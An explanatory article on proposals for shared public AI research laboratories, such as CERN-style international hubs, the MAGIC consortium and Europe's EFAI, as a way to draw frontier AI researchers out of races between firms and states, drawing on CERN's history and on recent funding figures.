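# Drawing AI researchers into shared projects instead of races between states and firms

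## What an AI race is, and what a shared project would change

Shared research projects are one proposed remedy for the competition among companies and governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Public institutions would invite people who build AI systems to work on a common project, in the hope that those who join will stop helping one competitor outrun another. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where European countries share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. "CERN for AI" now refers to several quite different schemes.

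### Why the racers hurry

An AI race is a contest between companies or states to build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Each developer gains from being first and so has a reason to spend less on safety.

When one AI company shortens its safety tests to release a model sooner, its competitors must do the same or lose ground. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, every company then ends up investing less in safety than it would like, while their relative positions stay much the same. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, even though both would rather go slowly together than hurry together. Formal models of AI racing go back at least to 2016. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Armstrong and colleagues showed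 that year how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

People inside the companies describe their situation this way. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI firms had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single firm from slowing down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. The petition is fair evidence that the signatories feel unable to slow down alone. But signing required little sacrifice, and OpenAI, one of the racing firms, helped shape the wording, so it is poor evidence of what they would give up for a slower pace.

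A firm acting alone seems willing to slow down for a matter of weeks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the October share prospectus of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as a sign that the company would not pace itself unless the whole industry did. A month later Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called that delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He rejected stopping altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

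Competition does not always make products less safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the things that can reverse the incentive to neglect safety. Amodei adds hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He is praising his own firm, but if he is even partly right, the people whom competitors want to hire have some power over how the race goes. The case for shared projects rests on the same power.

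Between states the prize is security and dominance more than market share. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take the goal to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. A state races to AGI, on their definition, when its decisions about AI spring mainly from the aim of getting there before others. They reconstruct the argument for racing, in order to attack it, from four assumptions:

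- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some other state is racing already, or probably will.

Only the last of these creates urgency, since a government that accepted the other three could still take its time if it had no rival in a hurry. That assumption can be self-fulfilling, because a state that speeds up out of fear gives its rival the same fear. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI could set off an intense one. On the American side, they can point to a congressional commission that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024,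 and to President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In their judgement, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The race between firms is therefore much easier to document than the race between states.

The two contests are still hard to separate, because American firms and policymakers cite China as a reason not to slow down. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a slowdown confined to the United States would not last long enough, and the two governments would probably have to agree to slow down together.

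### The people who build frontier models

The researchers in question are machine learning specialists who devise ways of training models, run the training on very large numbers of chips, and work out why the resulting models behave as they do. The wider field is large. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang counted 25,677 authors on the papers accepted for 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. From a sample of more than 10,000 of them, they estimated that 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. Peking University employed more of these authors than any other institution, whereas Google had employed the most in 2022.

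Most of those authors have never trained a frontier model, and some people who have trained one no longer publish, so a conference list is only a rough guide to who matters in the race. Company headcounts are too broad because they include everyone on the payroll. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). But when the research group Epoch AI analysed the firms' job advertisements, sales and related work made up 31 per cent of the open posts at Anthropic and 28 per cent at OpenAI. Both firms had thousands of staff in 2025, and Google DeepMind had more than either, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*. That ranking is uncertain because, as Epoch AI warns in the notes to its company database, Google's support staff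 may be counted outside its AI division, while OpenAI's are included in its total. Nobody has published a proper count of the people who can build a frontier model, but the number is probably in the low thousands.

At the end of 2026, the main American employers of AI researchers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In China, they include Alibaba and some smaller companies that release their models for anyone to download.

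They are few mainly because the skill comes with practice, and the practice needs compute, meaning the specialised chips and running time used to train and study AI models. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly three times what it spent on staff. Universities can teach the theory, but hardly any can give a student a frontier model to train. Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger wrote in *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research*, which the Diplomatic Courier republished in 2019, that the concentration of resources in a few corporations was already undercutting public research institutions. By September 2026, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier was warning in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that the firms draw away both professors and students.

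Scarcity gives these researchers leverage. "Talent is one of our most important advantages," Anthropic told investors in its prospectus (reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). The firms also poach from one another, and Anthropic's hires in 2026 included co-founders of OpenAI and of xAI (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*). Some researchers have begun to press their employers from within, an effort that elite researchers were leading as of October (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*).

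### Forms of shared project

A shared project is research in which parties that would otherwise compete pool staff, funding or results. In the schemes that concern researchers, the host is usually a public research institution, meaning a university, national laboratory, government institute or treaty organisation funded mainly with public money.

People first picture a shared project as a laboratory with one site, one large computer and its own staff. Fischer and Wenger proposed one in Switzerland for basic research. The first of the four functions they listed was to give the world's best AI professionals an attractive place to work; the others were managing risks, developing norms and training new researchers. A network of institutes is looser. Its members agree on a programme and divide the work, and the researchers stay where they are. In a joint fund, governments or companies pool only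 money, and a common board grants it to teams anywhere. Firms can also form a research consortium, with each sending some staff on secondment, a temporary posting during which the home employer keeps the job open.

The difference between these forms that matters most to a race is whether researchers leave the racing firms. A laboratory takes a researcher off a firm's staff for years, and a secondment does so for months. A network or a fund may leave researchers where they are, and then it can affect the race only through the research it pays for.

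### Four steps from an offer to a changed race

For a shared project to alter a race by drawing in researchers, four things have to happen in turn.

1. A public institution offers something that researchers want.
2. Researchers come.
3. They come from racing organisations, or would otherwise have joined one.
4. Their absence, or their new work, changes the race.

Hanneke, an invented example, is a Dutch engineer who trains models at a firm in San Francisco. A new public institute in Geneva offers her freedom to publish and about a third of her present salary, which she could live on. But an experiment that takes her an afternoon at the firm would occupy the institute's entire computer for a month. She couldn't do the work she wants to do there, so the attempt to draw her into a shared project fails at the first step.

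If the institute had a better machine, Hanneke would like to go, but she still may not. She will forfeit a block of shares if she resigns before the spring, and her husband has just found work in Oakland. Real recruiters face similar difficulties. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, had 35 staff in the summer of 2026 and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she could raise the money to grow many times over but was short of people. The Chinese finance site 金融界 (2026) relayed the interview in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*. METR is not a public institution, and it may want rarer skills than a large laboratory would, but few public employers could match that salary.

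Now suppose she does come, but she had already left the firm, worn out, and was about to take a teaching post in Delft. Most of her new colleagues are academics who are delighted with the machine but were never going to work for a racing company. The institute can announce two hundred excellent appointments without the racers having lost anyone. The third step therefore depends on where each person would otherwise have been, not on the number of appointments. A doctoral student who turns down a first job at OpenAI counts as much as an engineer who resigns from it.

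Suppose, finally, that Hanneke leaves the firm for the institute. Her employer may promote her deputy and give the rest of her work to AI systems. (Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code.) How much her absence matters depends on her replaceability, the degree to which an employer can make up for such a loss with other people, more compute or AI. A firm that cannot replace her might fall behind and take more risks as a result. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who lagged in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Playing a game is very different from running a company, but the result gives some reason to doubt that weakening a competitor makes it more careful.

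Her new work can also help or hurt. If she finds a cheaper training method and the institute publishes it, every racer can use it and the race speeds up. If she finds a better test for hidden faults in a model and all the firms adopt it, the race may become less dangerous without slowing down, which would also count as success.

### Four positions

Some people want an international laboratory open to rival powers, including the United States and China. They doubt that any existing public institution can manage the first step, so they propose building one large enough to make a serious offer. Others want a bloc laboratory, which friendly countries would share and close to their rivals. They doubt the second step when it involves rival powers, because they do not expect Washington and Beijing to let their best people work in the same building. A more modest camp would leave development with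 individual companies and countries and share only safety research, the work of making AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. This camp doubts the third step, because it does not expect the people who build frontier models to leave the racing firms in useful numbers. Governments and analysts who treat researchers as a national asset to be won from other countries doubt the fourth step, because a researcher who leaves one country's firms slows only that country and may let its rival take the lead.

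## One international laboratory open to rival powers

Supporters of an international laboratory begin by arguing that it is wasteful for the world's best AI researchers to work against one another. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Ian Hogarth (2023) complained that "such talented people are competing rather than collaborating". Hogarth, a British technology investor who later chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, knew many of these researchers. He wrote that they admitted in private that they had found no way to slow down together, and he believed they would welcome government intervention. One investor's conversations are weak evidence, but the petition that more than 1,200 AI employees signed three years later suggests that he understood them well.

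In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, explains what rivals would gain by joining forces. He points out that the best security engineer in the field now helps only one project, which may not have the most capable models. A joint project could put that engineer where the danger is greatest. If it were also far ahead of everyone else, it could stop to fix a safety problem without being overtaken, even by a small outfit that cut corners. Brundage also argues on moral grounds that no company or government should develop AI more intelligent than any human purely for its own ends, because everyone would bear the risks.

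He wants the United States to lead but doubts that the project could put off deciding whether to include China for long. A laboratory without China would not ease the American fear of losing to China, which is the main argument for haste. Supporters of the international laboratory largely agree on this, but they disagree about whether it should have competitors.

### A hub that has to win its staff

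Fischer and Wenger (2019), writing for the Center for Security Studies in Zurich, feared that governments had come to see AI mainly as a contest between great powers. Governments that think this way try to control who gets the technology, and research that used to be open becomes closed. Fischer and Wenger recommended science diplomacy, the use of scientific cooperation to improve relations between states. Switzerland, as a neutral country, would host an international centre for basic AI research committed to peaceful use, though the centre would have plenty of competitors.

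The hub's first function was to be an attractive workplace, and its other three functions depend on that. Without first-rate researchers, the hub would be a poor place to study the risks of AI or to train people, and few people would adopt the norms it proposed. Fischer and Wenger also hoped that researchers from several disciplines would meet there to build applications for particular global problems. Their plan does not prevent companies from continuing as before.

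In the Diplomatic Courier, Fischer and Wenger based their case for Switzerland on its neutrality, its stability and its experience of bringing many parties together. They also cited its technical universities and the global technology companies operating there. Switzerland already attracts many foreign scientists, and 66 per cent of the faculty at ETH Zurich and 70 per cent at EPFL in Lausanne are not Swiss, according to Swissinfo, the international service of the Swiss public broadcaster. Keeping AI specialists is harder, because American technology firms hire away many of those the two institutes train, according to Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026). The companies that Fischer and Wenger counted among the country's strengths would therefore also compete for the hub's staff. Their essay does not specify salaries, a budget or the size of the hub's computer,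 and those omissions matter more now that frontier research costs billions.

### A laboratory without competitors

In Hogarth's "Island" thought experiment, everyone trying to build what he calls God-like AI works inside one highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts are illegal, and companies can sell the resulting systems "off-island" only once someone has proved them safe. Hogarth, who held a small stake in Anthropic, said he would support a practical plan to turn the leading companies into an organisation like CERN.

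*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution based on the same idea. MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member governments would order cloud-computing companies to block any other training run above a set size, for which the paper suggests 10^24 arithmetic operations. Every frontier model of 2026 took more than that to train, so a ban at that level would now halt the AI industry's main research. Members would also restrict exports of AI chips to non-members. *IAEA and CERN for AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2024) adds an inspectorate and would let a country accumulate large amounts of compute only if it made a verifiable commitment to use it safely.

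MAGIC's researchers would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and look for designs whose workings they could understand and limit. They would move to more capable systems only after proving the existing ones safe. The consortium would share the benefits, such as new medicines, with all its members, including countries that had no part in the secret work.

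The Swiss hub would have to offer Hanneke, the engineer in San Francisco, something her firm could not match. Under MAGIC's monopoly, by contrast, her firm could no longer offer her a frontier model to train. She could join the consortium, work on smaller systems that remained legal, or find another occupation. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the consortium to attract the best people through its funding, reputation and exclusive access to resources, which is easy to believe on their assumptions. But the ban would have ended the race before Hanneke chose. The laboratory's role would be to give her skills a lawful use, which might make the ban easier for researchers to accept and an illicit project harder to staff.

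A researcher who joined MAGIC would give up the bargaining power she has when companies compete to hire her. MAGIC's staff would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", work in separate compartments, and face prison for disclosing classified information. A non-compete clause would keep them from similar AI projects after they left. A researcher who thought the consortium was being careless could resign, but she could not take her skills to a more careful laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single centre may also make slower progress on safety than many groups with different ideas. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would be somewhat less secure.

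They also say that they do not examine whether governments would agree to any of this. Brundage tries to avoid needing everyone to agree at once. In his plan, one company commits perhaps 1 per cent of its compute to the joint project, a second company does the same, and the first then raises its share to 3 per cent. Each promise can be conditional on enough others making it. Researchers would join along with their employers, so nobody would have to resign to take part. Employers may not want to join, but as a way of recruiting staff, his plan is easier to picture than either a new hub or a global ban.

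### How CERN began

Hogarth, Brundage and many others cite CERN as proof that such a laboratory can work. It is a particularly apt precedent for a recruitment scheme because, according to CERN's *Where did it all begin?*, its founders hoped to end a wartime drift of scientists to the United States, as well as to help unite Europe. They expected physicists to stay if Europe had machines as good as the American ones, but no European country was willing to pay for such machines alone.

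Quigg recounts that the American physicist Isidor Rabi helped start the process with a resolution at UNESCO in favour of regional research laboratories. An intergovernmental meeting in December 1951 agreed to set up a European council for nuclear research, and the provisional council chose Geneva as the site the next year. Twelve states signed the convention in 1953, including France and West Germany, which had been at war eight years before, and communist Yugoslavia. The laboratory came into being on 29 September 1954.

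Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025), an essay by a historian of the laboratory, explains that the founders chose to build a giant particle accelerator because it was expensive and had little or no direct military use. Nuclear energy was the fashionable science then, but governments would not have shared it because it had such obvious military and industrial uses.

Each member state sends two delegates to CERN's council, one for its government and one for its scientists, and has a single vote. Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, describes this arrangement in an essay on whether AI could use a similar body. Governments fund the laboratory directly, and the treaty gives it legal immunities that a national laboratory lacks. Yugoslavia left in 1962 and Spain in 1969, both for financial reasons, according to the European history archive CVCE (2012). CERN provided training for countries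 with few physicists and lent instruments to their national laboratories, so that they had people who could use the facilities they were paying for.

CERN grew from 1,166 employees and visiting scientists at the end of 1960 to 2,530 in 1965, according to the CERN Courier. It is much harder to show that these people would otherwise have emigrated. The first director-general, Felix Bloch, was a Swiss-born Nobel laureate whom the founders brought over from Stanford, and he went back after about a year. American experimentalists came in the late 1950s, mostly for short visits or sabbaticals. One was Leon Lederman of Columbia University, who, according to the Courier, went home determined to return.

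Twelve years after the founding, Physics Today's *Brain drain spills over* (1966) described the migration of scientists as a growing conflict between the United States and the rest of the world. According to a commentary relayed in Physics Today's *Europe as the center of physics* (2008), the drain from Europe continued into the 1990s. Both are about scientists in general, so the drain may have been smaller among particle physicists. The most favourable evidence comes from *The shifting balance of power in experimental particle physics* (Irvine, Martin and colleagues, 1986), which analysed publications and citations and found that Europe had taken the lead from the United States in experimental high-energy physics. That was a success, about thirty years after CERN opened, but citations don't show where the physicists would otherwise have lived. Finding out would require comparing the emigration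 of European particle physicists with that of, say, European chemists, who had no new laboratory to stay for. CERN probably kept some people in Europe by giving them a machine worth staying for, but nobody knows how many.

CERN is also a weaker precedent for uniting rivals than its reputation suggests, because its early members were mostly friendly countries. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was a founding member. Yugoslavia was the only communist country to join before the end of the Cold War, and it had already quarrelled with Stalin. Shells and Pebbles describes CERN's purpose as rebuilding European physics so that Europe could compete with the United States. Soviet and Eastern European physicists took part in exchanges with CERN, and Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto note that historians have found a high degree of East-West exchange in physics generally. But exchanging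 visitors requires much less of governments than owning a laboratory together.

### How far the comparison holds

No industry competed with CERN to hire physicists for the same work. A physicist who turned down CERN in 1958 would most likely have gone to another accelerator, at a university or a national laboratory, on an academic salary. AI researchers can do much the same research at a company for far more money than a public institute would pay them. Even METR, with its high salaries, could not find enough people. A voluntary hub would face this competition with every job offer, and CERN's history offers little guidance on how to overcome it.

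CERN's lack of military value mattered at least as much. Under its convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". States could agree to this because they gave up nothing by doing so. AI has obvious military uses, and Hogarth mentions an experienced American pilot who lost a simulated dogfight to an AI system in 2020. Brundage calls military use one of the hardest parts of his plan and admits that he does not know how to handle it. A joint project could exclude military work and rely on separate arms control agreements, or it could include defensive military work. Either way, governments would be sharing something that their armed forces want.

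The convention also requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. A hub for basic research could promise the same, and the freedom to publish might be its main attraction for researchers tired of company secrecy. MAGIC could not make that promise, because Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. They warn that if a technique for getting the same ability out of a smaller model leaked, it would make the largest models much more powerful. Their model for secrecy is the Manhattan Project. An institution with those rules may be justified, but it would not appeal to scientists the way CERN does.

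Negotiations could also take too long. CERN took two years and nine months to get from the first UNESCO resolution to ratification. Switzerland will host an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). If governments began talks on an AI laboratory there and moved as quickly as CERN's founders, they would finish in the spring of 2030, which is very late in a race whose leaders are months apart. Construction would be less of a problem. Chatham House points out that CERN's largest accelerator took a decade and more than 10,000 scientists and engineers to design and build, whereas an AI laboratory can start with some chips and add more.

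Physicists have to go to an accelerator to work with it, but AI researchers can use a distant computer from home, so Hausenloy and colleagues see no need for everyone to move to a single site. Remote work makes it easier to take part, and Hanneke's husband could keep his job in Oakland, but it also makes it easier for researchers to join without leaving a firm in the AI race.

### Objections and replies

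The Chatham House essay treats a CERN for AI as a credible way to do some safety research but lists possible problems. Its most damaging objection to a voluntary hub is that an institute devoted to safer systems and public goods would probably not own the most capable AI, so its researchers would depend on companies to learn how the newest models behave. The essay accepts that this would make the job less attractive to some people. The institute's supporters can ask for privileged access to the companies' models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised access to selected outside researchers, though Chatham House doubts how much a voluntary promise is worth. Governments could make the companies share safety information, as they do in aerospace. That would help the institute's research a good deal, but it would not give engineers who want to build frontier models a reason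 to join.

Safety researchers who moved to Geneva would also see less of what goes on inside the companies, which is a problem if the best safety work has to happen close to the systems it concerns. But an institute with access to several companies' models could compare them, which no single company can do. Recruiting researchers from capabilities teams would take nothing away from safety, but a company that lost members of its safety team might become less careful.

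Chatham House also fears that the big technology firms could dominate the institute. As protection, it suggests a council like CERN's, where each state has one vote and no member can dominate. This solves only part of the problem, because a company that can withdraw access to its models has influence without a vote.

Companies as well as governments worry about security. The institute might need its own copy of a model to test it properly, and each extra copy could be stolen. Chatham House replies that older models are good enough for some research, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Brundage's joint project would start by designing secure chips and data centres, and would only later pool the knowledge that makes AI more capable. That order makes sense, but the project would have least to offer ambitious model builders in its early years,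 when it would most need to attract them.

The last objection is the rivalry between the United States and China, where most of the leading AI laboratories are. Chatham House judges that founding an international body is arguably harder now than just after the Second World War. Brundage, who does not claim to have solved the problem, answers that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, and that there would be a serious possibility of both taking part if the early work on security were open enough. Hausenloy and colleagues would put the laboratory in a country on good terms with both, such as Singapore, and would let more countries join the ban than take part in the most sensitive research.

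A neutral site would not keep politics out of the laboratory. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status. Chatham House cites this as a sign that CERN can protect itself against the actions of a single state. That is reasonable for a laboratory of mostly friendly countries, but the example is discouraging for one meant to keep rivals working together, because the cooperation broke down when relations were at their worst.

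### Neutral hubs since 2019

Nobody has built the hub that Fischer and Wenger described. The closest in spirit may be Lab42, which opened in a villa in Davos in July 2022. Its founder, the neuroscientist Pascal Kaufmann, wanted a politically neutral centre for research on human-level AI. His team looked for talent by setting online puzzles that machine learning systems could not then solve, and the winners received cash and an invitation to Davos. About 100 scientists and partners visited in the first months, but the laboratory, which was funded by donations, employed only a dozen researchers, according to Swissinfo's *A ‘neutral’ hub for artificial intelligence in the Swiss Alps*. Kaufmann thought that a real breakthrough would need hundreds of thousands of scientists. In the same article, Fischer still considered Switzerland a credible host, but she said that cooperation on AI had become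 increasingly difficult, citing American controls on chip exports to China.

The Swiss government chose a looser design when it launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. The founding members, as the Greater Zurich Area lists them, were the Swiss foreign ministry, ETH Zurich and its supercomputing centre, EPFL, a Finnish computing centre, a European network of AI researchers and Data Science Africa. None of them is American or Chinese. ICAIN matches scientific projects in developing countries with supercomputers and expert help, according to Swissinfo. The UN telecommunications agency's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeats the description "CERN for AI" and cites a partnership with AI Singapore that uses a Swiss language model to develop AI for Southeast Asia. ICAIN may be very useful to scientists in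 developing countries, but it does not try to hire researchers away from frontier companies, so it provides little evidence about whether a neutral laboratory could.

Switzerland has some compute to offer. The Swiss AI Initiative, which the two federal institutes lead, planned to distribute 10 to 20 million hours of chip time in 2026. Researchers abroad can apply if they have a Swiss partner. That amount of time equals about 1,100 to 2,300 chips running nonstop for a year. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, 20 million hours would be worth $60 million, less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of that year. Marcel Salathé, co-director of EPFL's AI centre, told Swissinfo that the country "cannot afford to be compute constrained" when AI was growing so fast.

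Its universities have also found it hard to stay equally open to both rivals. The number of Chinese students at ETH Zurich rose from 271 in 2010 to 1,362 in 2023, and the institute's plans to screen applicants from "risk countries" have alarmed Chinese academics, Swissinfo reported. Universities have good reasons to guard against the transfer of military technology, but such screening might make Chinese researchers less willing to join a neutral laboratory.

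Governments still meet in Geneva to discuss AI. The city held the first Global Dialogue on AI governance in July 2026 (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026) and will host the 2027 summit. At a preparatory meeting in Bengaluru in December 2026, Indian and Swiss participants discussed data sharing, access to computing and data centres' energy use, according to IANS's *India, Switzerland look at closer ties on AI infrastructure* (2026). IANS reported no discussion of a joint laboratory.

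## Laboratories pooled by a group of countries

Governments that do not expect the United States and China to share a laboratory can still build one with friendly countries. Most plans for such a laboratory come from Europe, where supporters worry mainly about cost and dependence. Frontier research costs more than any one European country seems willing to spend, and Europe can lose access to AI it buys from abroad. At a Paris summit in December 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. She said Europe had to invest "where the risks of dependency are the greatest", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

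The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has made the most detailed case for pooling. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025, argues that Europe trains plenty of good AI researchers but has never brought enough of them together with enough money and compute, and that no existing European institution can do so. Universities judge researchers by their publications and split them up among departments. Companies face fragmented markets and cautious investors, so they prefer small improvements. The EU's main fund for early-stage technologies had €256 million for 2024, while DARPA, the American military's research agency, had $4.1 billion.

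### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026, together with the European Commission. EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory committed to open science, according to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Its founders intend it for research that is "too long-term for private venture capital alone" and needs more compute and engineering than a university can provide. They also want it to keep AI talent in Europe and lead to new companies.

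The founders put the starting budget at more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years. One is Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. Another is AMD, an American chip designer, although the project is meant to strengthen European sovereignty. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year on public computers, also for five years.

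That is five to ten times what the Swiss AI Initiative planned to distribute in 2026, or about 11,400 chips running nonstop. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier for Swiss chip time, it would be worth $300 million a year. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every six days in the first half of 2026. EFAI's machines would probably be too limited for an engineer used to working at a frontier company, though they might delight a university researcher.

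Some of the money has also only been pledged so far. Open Future (2026) warned in June that widely cited figures for AI funding often mix actual spending with pledges, which makes them hard to verify or compare. EFAI's private money is pledged over five years, and governments "are planning" its public chip time. The founders also still have to set up its legal entity, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which EU countries can use to run digital projects together. The Commission has promised to speed up the approvals.

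France, Germany and the Commission had announced the project in November 2025 as the European Frontier AI Initiative. They offered researchers competitive salaries, scientific freedom, efficient computing and unusual data, according to CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that, according to an internal document, 30 top researchers supported the project. This is encouraging, since a laboratory that eminent researchers disliked would have little hope of hiring anyone. But a professor might support a new laboratory because it will have a large computer, without intending to leave her university. It is unknown how many of the supporters would take a job there, or how many would otherwise work for a company in the race.

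In January the founders still planned to launch in late March, but they launched eight months late. The laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. A year and a half from announcement to opening would be quick by CERN's standards but is slow by those of European officials, one of whom had just set a deadline that Euronews reported under the headline *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Under that deadline, EFAI would have five to fourteen months left when it opened.

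MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists four early priorities for the initiative. Two are reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The frontier companies already work on both with far more compute. The other two are physical AI, for robots and other machines, and world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. A smaller laboratory may find it easier to compete in these two areas.

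Other European non-profits have had the same idea. KE:SAI, founded by the Paris laboratory Kyutai and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, works on world models and is already hiring, according to ELLIS's job advertisement, *Research Scientist in World Models and Autonomy*. If EFAI recruits from laboratories like this one, it will move people around within European public research without drawing anyone away from the race.

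### What a larger laboratory would look like

In *Building CERN for AI*, CFG estimated that its proposed laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, or at least €10 billion a year. EFAI's first €1 billion comes to about €200 million a year if it has to last for the five years of the private commitment. Even if the public chip time is valued at $3 an hour and added to that, CFG's laboratory would cost more than twenty times as much per year.

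CFG also wanted a wider membership than EFAI's, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, because London, Zurich and Toronto are major centres of AI research. Other countries could join later as partial members, contributing less and having no access to the most sensitive work. EFAI's seven founding countries all belong to the EU. It can still try to hire people from London or Zurich, but it will have to persuade them to join a project that doesn't have their own governments among its founders.

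Under CFG's proposal, the board would consist of political representatives of the member countries. CFG's researchers considered a board of scientists but decided that appearing politically neutral would only invite hidden influence. Supporters of a Swiss hub, by contrast, see neutrality as its main attraction. Companies could advise the board CFG proposes but would have no control over it. Managers would make the daily decisions, because CFG feared that governments would otherwise steer money towards their own industries.

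Much of the research would take place elsewhere. Programme directors, chosen for their ideas and energy, would spend three months defending a plan before independent experts. Those who succeeded would get five to seven years and wide freedom to fund teams at universities and companies across Europe. CFG took this method from DARPA, which avoids hiring permanent researchers so that it can work with whoever suits each problem. A second group of programmes would use in-house teams for work that requires secrecy or long collaboration, such as training large models.

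The researchers whom the directors funded at universities and companies would stay with their employers, so only the in-house teams might draw someone like Hanneke, the engineer in San Francisco. But CFG expects most sensitive work to take place in those teams, with very limited outside collaboration. If she wanted to leave her firm for the freedom to publish, the teams best suited to her skills might offer the least of it.

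CFG would make the laboratory's models less open as they became more capable. At first, anyone could download them. When a model became too risky for that, the laboratory would license it to approved companies. Customers could use the most dangerous models only as a service run by the laboratory. EFAI's founders have promised open science, but if their research succeeds, they will also face the problem of models that are too risky to release openly.

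CFG also worried that European hiring rules would drive good people away. It said the EU's AI Office had struggled to attract well-known leaders and technical staff, while Britain's AI Safety Institute had quickly overcome bureaucratic obstacles. It therefore recommended a joint undertaking, a form of partnership under EU law, which it thought could combine public accountability with some of a start-up's speed.

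### The Commission's "CERN for AI"

Von der Leyen has used the CERN comparison for a much looser arrangement. In February 2025 she announced €20 billion for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, and called the partnership behind them "akin to a CERN for AI", as quoted in European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*. Scientists and companies could train large models there, but they would bring their own projects, and the scientists would keep their own employers.

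Advocates of a real laboratory objected, and Pataki and Reddel called for a large, dedicated European effort in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*. Their employer, CFG, had already criticised the Commission's earlier and smaller AI factories in its blueprint, saying they lacked both scale and a research strategy. Each factory could spend at most €400 million on compute, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips, while OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000.

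Von der Leyen is right that CERN exists to provide machines for visiting scientists. But physicists go there to work on the same experiments, whereas customers of a computing centre may never meet. A gigafactory could spare a European start-up from buying its own chips without giving its researchers a reason to stop competing with other start-ups.

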